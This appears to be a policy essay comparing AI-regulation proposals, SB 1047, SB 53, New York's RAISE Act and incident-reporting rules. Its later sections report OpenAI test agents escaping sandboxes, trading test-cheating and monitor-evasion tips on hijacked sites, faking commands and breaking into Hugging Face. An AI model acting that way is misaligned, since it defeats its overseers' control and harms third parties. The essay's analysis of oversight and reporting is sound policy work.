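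On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein ran separate checks and confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the work also proves a more general version. Human understanding of the proof lags behind its verification. Rubinstein's readable account, written with the help of several AI models, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

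Few readers in November 2025 would have taken the forecast to allow for a year like this one. One could still defend it by stressing the word "independently", since Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI chose which problems to give its model. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians can still decide which mathematics is worth doing. One could also say that mathematics is not a science, because it needs no experiments. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who keep moving the threshold after AI has crossed it. He recalls that twenty years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have treated AI solutions to the most famous problems in mathematics as a reason to panic.

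Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper argument holds up better than the forecast. They expect real-world constraints to limit AI's progress, and mathematics is one of the few fields where those constraints hardly apply. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, while a new drug needs years of trials. The group had also expected AI to be useful wherever people can check its work. A stronger test of the normal technology view would be a series of AI discoveries in medicine or engineering that spread just as quickly.

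### Whether the policies needed the forecasts

The group presented its policy proposals as sensible in any future, and most of them don't depend on the forecasts. The points about alignment and critical systems are based on the faults of present AI systems. Audits, whistleblower protection and expert officials would be useful whether strong AGI arrives in 2030 or never. The warning about a secret intelligence explosion is conditional, so Narayanan and Kapoor could sign it while doubting that one would happen.

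The failed forecast about science strengthens the case for openness. The Navier–Stokes result and the summer's progress on the Riemann hypothesis came from models the public couldn't use. Outsiders learned what these models could do because the companies chose to announce it, and a company that made a similar advance in AI research might prefer to keep it secret.

Support for diffusion depends more on the forecasts. The group described the benefits of AI that people can still control, and expected industries to hand over tasks to it slowly, as they became convinced it was reliable. If companies handed over tasks much faster, they would have less time to discover a system's faults before relying on it.

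The agreement about control could end for a similar reason. If strong AGI came early, the two sides would still agree that alignment was unsolved, but the *AI 2027* team would no longer trust the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

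## State transparency laws, from California's vetoed bill to 2026

The joint statement called for transparency but didn't specify which companies must publish what, or what happens to those that refuse. State legislators have had to decide both. California's legislature first tried in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

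### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to expensive modifications of those models. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the bill's text after late amendments in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

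The strictest clause barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included a biological weapon that caused mass casualties and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If a violation hurt someone or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

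Some supporters thought the late amendments had badly weakened the bill. Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz, who complained that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Her complaint slightly overstates the change, because the amended text still covered imminent threats and let the attorney general seek a court order. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

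Opponents objected most to what the bill might do to open models. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* argued that its liability rules would make frontier open-source AI challenging, if not impossible. Under the bill, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies of it caused critical harm, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. The newsletter also objected that the bill required compliance with safety standards that did not exist and would put inexpert officials in charge.

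*Blenders Versus Bombs*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised another objection, citing Narayanan and Kapoor for the idea that safety is a property of applications, not of models. The same electric motor could end up in a blender or a guided bomb, so the essay recommended regulating the blender and the bomb. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

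### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the fight

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the opposition to the California bill without taking a position themselves. They write that some opponents were companies protecting their interests, while others were scholars and advocates for progress. In their experience, many of these scholars and advocates thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its reasons for the bill convinced only people who already accepted the bill's unstated premises.

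That explanation closely matches their own view of when the state may restrict freedom, which suggests that they sympathized with these opponents. But the passage only offers an explanation of why a camp formed, so citing it as a declaration against SB 1047 would be wrong.

Their alternative is easier to trace. During the debate, a group of scholars published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), which set five priorities:

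- understanding AI risks better
- making the design and development of AI more transparent
- monitoring harms after deployment
- developing defenses against identified risks
- building trust and reducing fragmentation in the AI community

*A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* cites the dispute over SB 1047 in its abstract as a sign that researchers and policymakers don't agree on what evidence should be the basis for policy. The paper's five priorities all reappear in Narayanan and Kapoor's program, the last in almost the same words.

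### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a different approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices, since they have most of the technical expertise, and publish the evidence behind them, while public bodies would check their claims. SB 53 puts much of this into law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), by two Carnegie researchers, calls the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

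The law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the minimum training cost. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering such things as its release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on using it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must:

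- publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a justification within 30 days whenever they materially change the framework
- summarize their risk assessments for each new model, with the results and the extent to which outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

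The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

One exception in SB 53 looks a lot like the "marginal risk" test that Narayanan and Kapoor favor. Information from a model doesn't count toward catastrophic risk if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". Because the law excludes foundation models from the comparison, the baseline doesn't rise with each new model.

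A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for requiring companies to disclose their intentions but not to prove that their models are safe. This is a little unfair, since a company that breaks its published promises can face a fine. But companies choose what to promise, so a developer with a vague framework runs less legal risk than a rival with a strict one, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the text vague.

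### The two bills compared

The last column of the table shows which duties appear in the policy program of the 2025 essay.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | In Narayanan and Kapoor's program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, for large developers | Yes, as transparency |
| Publish findings about risk | A redacted audit report every year | Summaries with each new model | Yes, as transparency |
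| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor | Every year from 2026 | No | Not in the essay, but in the joint statement |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
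| Identify cloud computing customers | Yes | No | No |

SB 53 kept a version of all four duties that the essay recommends and dropped the three that appear in neither the essay nor the joint statement. I don't think this proves that the skeptics shaped the law. Industry groups also lobbied, and a bill that loses its most burdensome duties tends to be left with reporting requirements. AI safety groups still supported the bill, as did labor organizations and Anthropic, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The opponents it lists include the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.

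Both camps support outside audits, but SB 53 doesn't require them. An earlier draft would have required them from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed regular audits in the joint statement six weeks after Newsom signed the law.

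### What changed in the drafting

Both camps wanted transparency, but about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for it from "developers of high-stakes AI systems". Epic's sepsis tool is one such system, but SB 53 wouldn't cover it, because training it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations and its errors don't kill 50 people in one incident.

Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that scams, nonconsensual intimate imagery, bias and privacy violations were already causing harm, while the evidence was only partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53 deals with the last three risks and leaves out the harms already occurring. That focus makes sense if the aim is to gather evidence where it is thin. It suits safety advocates well but offers much less to skeptics who care most about present harms.

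The public also sees only part of this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they cut and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use go to state officials and are exempt from California's public records law. Secrecy is reasonable for a report that would help an attacker, but Narayanan and Kapoor want this information largely so that independent researchers can study how AI fails. Those researchers will get only anonymized annual summaries.

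SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have covered employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

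Employees who qualify have fairly strong rights. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a firing, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

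SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, as the insider does in *AI 2027*. They also don't cover someone who reports that a chatbot is harming teenagers, unless the company has also violated SB 53. Safety advocates and skeptics can both support whistleblowers in general but disagree about whom the law should protect.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though the legislature doesn't have to act on the recommendations. This is one concrete way to follow Narayanan and Kapoor's vague advice to be ready to change course.

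### New York's RAISE Act

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* said New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then still a bill, could become the second major state law of this kind. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

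Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky deployment and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their safety frameworks. Unlike California's law, it creates an oversight office, housed in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it has no whistleblower section of its own. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether companies will comply.

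Two governors therefore removed or vetoed the same ban within 15 months, while the duty to publish survived both times.

### Early evidence on compliance

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, but there is little public evidence about how well companies follow it. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general don't have to publish their first summaries until January 2027. Singer and colleagues say California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that the state needs more capacity to evaluate what companies report. They also consider some basic choices unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be.

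Companies may not publicly disclose all the safety incidents they know about. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press, 2026).

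The gap doesn't in itself violate SB 53, which requires developers to report only a narrow class of incidents, and to the state rather than the public. Both news accounts describe claims under broader state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, but the only penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is a fine.

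The case supports both camps' argument for mandatory transparency, because voluntary disclosure apparently left out most of the incidents. It also gives safety advocates a reason to say transparency isn't enough, since a complete public list would have helped researchers but wouldn't have stopped the agents.

### California's November 2026 proposals

Newsom had partly accepted that view by September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based policy with Narayanan, was one of the expert advisers, but her role doesn't indicate what Narayanan thinks of the recommendations.

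In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's office proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting each write its own. Independent organizations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down a model. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the "kill switch" would be several layers of intervention.

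The new proposal goes further than SB 1047 because it would let the state order a shutdown itself. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to state in advance when they would do so, but the attorney general would have had to ask a court to force a shutdown.

These are still recommendations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them starting in January. They think the states may be the best hope for fast action.

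### Where the skeptics' support would probably end

The part of SB 1047 that skeptics would most likely reject is its ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The provisions before it require a developer to prepare, document or disclose. The ban would have let prosecutors and courts decide that a model was too dangerous for anyone to have, before it had harmed anybody. It also covered the risk from modified copies, so a cautious company might never have released an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor have explicitly opposed licensing and bans on open-weight models, so it is fairly safe to infer that they would oppose this clause.

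The amended bill, however, required only "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and Narayanan and Kapoor are less wary of liability than of precaution. But liability under the bill would have covered uses the developer couldn't foresee.

The 2026 proposals are harder to place. All the statements in the middle column below are older than the proposals.

| California's proposal | What Narayanan and Kapoor have said | What one can infer |
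|---|---|---|
| Independent testing during training and deployment | They endorsed regular independent audits | Support, unless failing a test blocks release |
| Baseline standards for all AI companies | They want transparency but oppose licenses to build models | Support for reporting standards, and opposition to any that only large companies could meet |
| Procedures for shutting a model down | They want people to be able to limit systems and reverse their actions | Support where the company runs the model itself |
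| Emergency shutdown orders from the state | Precaution is sometimes warranted, but anticipated harm needs a stronger justification | Possible support after an actual incident, and opposition to an order based on a forecast |

Small differences in wording could greatly change what future bills do. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only models "controlled by" the developer, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. If a new bill omitted that limit, no company could comply after releasing a model openly, so the requirement would effectively ban open-weight models. Similarly, requiring companies to publish an auditor's findings is a transparency measure, but it would become a licensing rule if they had to pass the audit before release.

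### Whether Congress should override the states

Congress could make all of this moot by overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and SB 1047 would have done the same. In 2025, as Government Technology reported, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's spending package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The idea has returned in several federal bills in 2026.

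A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from adopting stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would also set a floor.

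The best argument for a ceiling is the volume of state legislation. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Large companies can comply with dozens of different rules more easily than small ones can, so skeptics who fear concentration have some reason to want uniform rules. But most of those bills deal with subjects like deepfakes and biased software, and very few resemble SB 53.

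Narayanan and Kapoor's essay favors having several regulators, which suggests that federal law should set a floor for state rules, since a ceiling would leave only one regulator. This is again an inference from a general principle, and the principle doesn't commit them to supporting every state law. The same principle would also count against a little-noticed clause of SB 53 that bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

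The skeptics want evidence, which gives them another reason to prefer a national minimum that states can exceed. California's disclosure law has been in effect for less than a year, and New York's hasn't taken effect yet. If Congress replaced both with a weaker national rule in 2027, it would end the test of these laws just as the first official reports appeared.

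## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Safety advocates and skeptics both want companies to report serious AI failures, and several laws now require it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. American reporting laws probably didn't require a full account of the breach.

### What news reports miss

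Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reporting to be mandatory, partly because the AI Incident Database depends on news coverage. The database will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but it may miss software that wrongly rejects insurance claims unless a patient contacts a reporter. If the number of entries rises, researchers can't easily tell whether AI is failing more often or journalists are covering its failures more.

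Automated tracking adds errors of its own. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. In May 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and that September the OECD published three entries about the takeover. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dated it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dated its start to May 2023. The third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combined the takeover with the Hugging Face breach. Anyone who used these entries to count incidents by year would get both the number and the years wrong.

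### What the laws require

A reporting law relies on somebody who already knows about a failure, usually the company that built the system, to report it. The law has to define an incident, set a deadline and name an office to receive reports. Companies and employees also need some protection, or they may keep quiet for fear of fines or dismissal. In US aviation, for instance, pilots can report close calls to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations they report within ten days. Somebody also has to share the findings so that other companies can learn from them.

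| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | "Serious incidents", which the code extends to serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the act, and 2 to 15 days in the code |
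| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Protection | Whistleblower rights for some employees | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| Sharing | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 | No routine duty to share lessons with other developers |

SB 53's four kinds of incident are:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
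- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm on the law's catastrophic scale (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage)
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Members of the public can send in reports too, according to CalMatters (2025).

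Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the institute LawAI, point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. New York's law takes effect in January and will give developers 72 hours to report such an incident.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, certain violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, and kept it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. A faulty sepsis warning that led to one patient's death would fit the definition, though hospital software and general-purpose models fall under different parts of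 the act.

The EU deadlines in the table come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed. It allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the two-day and fifteen-day limits to Article 55 of the act, but the only deadline in that article is "without undue delay".

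### How the breach unfolded

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, and relied on isolated test environments to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They shared notes, looked for ways to cheat on the test and, without being told to attack Hugging Face, broke into its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

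According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of those signs. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, but OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents had built a new board by July 8.

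The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face detected them, announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were, and told law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until July 19. OpenAI linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day and publicly identified its models on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

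Researchers from METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research later investigated the breach. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and that 700 of them worked together on the attack, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026).

### The dates and the deadlines

The table counts from July 20, when OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

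| Rule | Deadline | Did OpenAI have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (15 days) | August 4 | No, according to state officials |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | July 23, if it had been in effect | No, because it wasn't |
| EU code of practice (5 days) | July 25 | Probably, and OpenAI did notify the EU |

OpenAI disclosed the breach before any of these dates, so a shorter deadline would have changed little. A broader definition of a reportable incident might have mattered more. If the law had required a report whenever agents got around their developer's controls, the signs in late May would have triggered a 15-day deadline in mid-June, about a month before the break-in. But a reporting duty helps only if someone recognizes the incident, and the right people at OpenAI apparently didn't. LawAI therefore wants to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

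### Why the breach fell through the gaps

California officials told a local news site that the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four incident categories require harm of a scale or kind that didn't occur. Only the deception category could have applied, but Arnold and Llerena found reasons for doubt about each part of it.

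When they wrote in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had merely used every available means to solve the task. The later investigation strengthens the case for deception. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another, though these seemed to be small and fairly obvious trials.

The exception for tests is also open to interpretation. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the clause more narrowly, which fits its wording better. On their reading, it excludes only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

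They thought the requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Under this requirement, a company has to judge how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether it must file a report, but officials want the report partly to help them make that judgment.

The state would have learned very little even from a reportable incident. SB 53 requires a developer to report only the date of the incident, a "short and plain" description of it, why it meets the definition, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to order an investigation or a follow-up report.

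The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI calls the internal model behind most of the attack comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, but hasn't published figures that show whether it passed that threshold. LawAI recommends applying the duty to every foundation model a frontier developer has, because smaller models will probably soon match today's best.

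European law covered the incident less directly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that none of the harms in the act's definition clearly fits. The closest is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice both include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

The act also arguably doesn't apply to models that a company never puts on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release its internal model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9, took part in the incident too. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything.

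OpenAI's record under the same rules is uneven. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company didn't report this to the AI Office. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why.

### The wiki incident

In September, the public learned of another incident from May. OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board to trade ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitoring. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Researchers from the nonprofit Nightingale found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agents.

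It isn't clear how long OpenAI had known about the hijacking. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter wrote on September 4, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that company officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Moody wrote that OpenAI had known for many months, which is longer than Reuters's sources said. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The agents had used the site for roughly two months by then, so if employees shut them down, somebody at the company knew by about July.

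OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It described the incident as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed, and complained that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It has since published a voluntary framework, which helps, but a company can abandon a voluntary framework when disclosure would hurt the company.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover the wiki incident or the cases in which systems from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach, he and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether this proved the need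 for mandatory rules.

The contrast is suggestive, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. If the report arrived after the Reuters story, the European reporting duty had achieved very little. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found the agents' traces on a dozen more websites, so neither voluntary disclosure nor European law had given the public a full list of the sites involved.

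### A security failure or a loss of control

Many commentators thought talk of "rogue" agents understated OpenAI's responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards was a human decision (*OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, likewise argued that describing the agents as a civilization or a conspiracy distracts from human failures at OpenAI. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce accidents however careful their operators are.

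This reading fits the normal technology view. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI like "a separate species", and they have long recommended limiting what each system can reach. OpenAI's findings also support this reading. The company found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. It also found that its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if the company had turned it on for these tests.

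Safety advocates saw the breach as a warning about control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the think tank CSET, called the breach a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner (2026)). Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, wrote that compared with cheating by models six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". This is a personal judgment, and there is no scale to check it against. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot".

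Missing safeguards don't fully explain some of the behavior the investigation found. A training run that contributed to the internal model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized but continued anyway, one of them after receiving a "GO" message from another agent. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI had not given any of them permission for the attack, so Cools overstated his case when he said the system had followed specific instructions.

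The wiki incident is also evidence that agents may behave this way outside hacking tests. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Reuters that the messages suggested this. Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and the evidence fits that view best. Better engineering would probably have prevented this breach, but it was needed because training had produced agents that would attack a stranger's computers to pass a test.

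### Whether one rule would serve both readings

California is already revising its incident reporting rule. Newsom's September order asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like this one, and in November he proposed expanding incident reporting. In August, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

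Among other changes, LawAI recommends requiring a report whenever one of these things happens, even if nobody is hurt:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, alters them or steals them
- a model gets around its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own
- an incident damages or disrupts critical infrastructure

Engineers can observe all of these, so someone who blames a badly built test environment and someone who fears an AI takeover could file the same report about Hugging Face. They would not first have to agree on whether the agents had deceived anyone or how close the world had come to catastrophe.

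A security engineer would read the incident report to learn how strong the test environment was, how long detection took, and whether the company had ignored earlier signs. A safety advocate would care more about what the agents were rewarded for, whether they hid their actions, and how hard it was to stop them. Arnold and Llerena's list of questions for OpenAI includes nearly all of this, so one longer reporting form might meet both needs.

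People with very different politics asked for the same information. Toner and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both wanted OpenAI to share far more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face and a leading advocate of open models, also called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*).

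Reporting near misses is more contentious. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research nonprofit GovAI, recommends requiring developers to report them, including those that occur during training and internal use. The late-May signs at OpenAI are a good reason to do so. On the other side, Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 for choosing disclosure over rigid technical requirements, and an agency with few experts could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest collecting less urgent incidents in periodic reports, which would limit the work involved. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the burden on small firms would be slight in any case.

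The reporting duty would also have to cover more than developers. In another 2026 incident, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it. The institute published an account of the incident, but a law that binds only AI companies wouldn't have required a government evaluator to do so.

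The camps are more likely to disagree about who should be allowed to read the reports. Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence that independent researchers can use, while a safety advocate may care most about getting a fast, confidential warning to officials who can act on it. LawAI would allow confidential alerts to developers whose systems have the same weakness, and anonymized findings for the public. Researchers would probably still want the full reports once companies had fixed the weaknesses.

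LawAI's four triggers would still miss the everyday harms that SB 53 leaves out, such as scams and faulty hospital software. Those harms need a separate reporting duty for the companies and hospitals that use AI, with a much lower threshold for harm and no minimum computing power.

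## Safe harbors, outside audits and government expertise

Under a reporting law, a company can report only the failures it has noticed. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the Hugging Face breach without understanding them, and outside researchers found the agents' messages on the German wiki. Both camps want more outsiders to test AI systems, including independent researchers, professional auditors and government experts. Nearly all of them currently need the companies' permission to do so.

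### Why good-faith testers risk a ban

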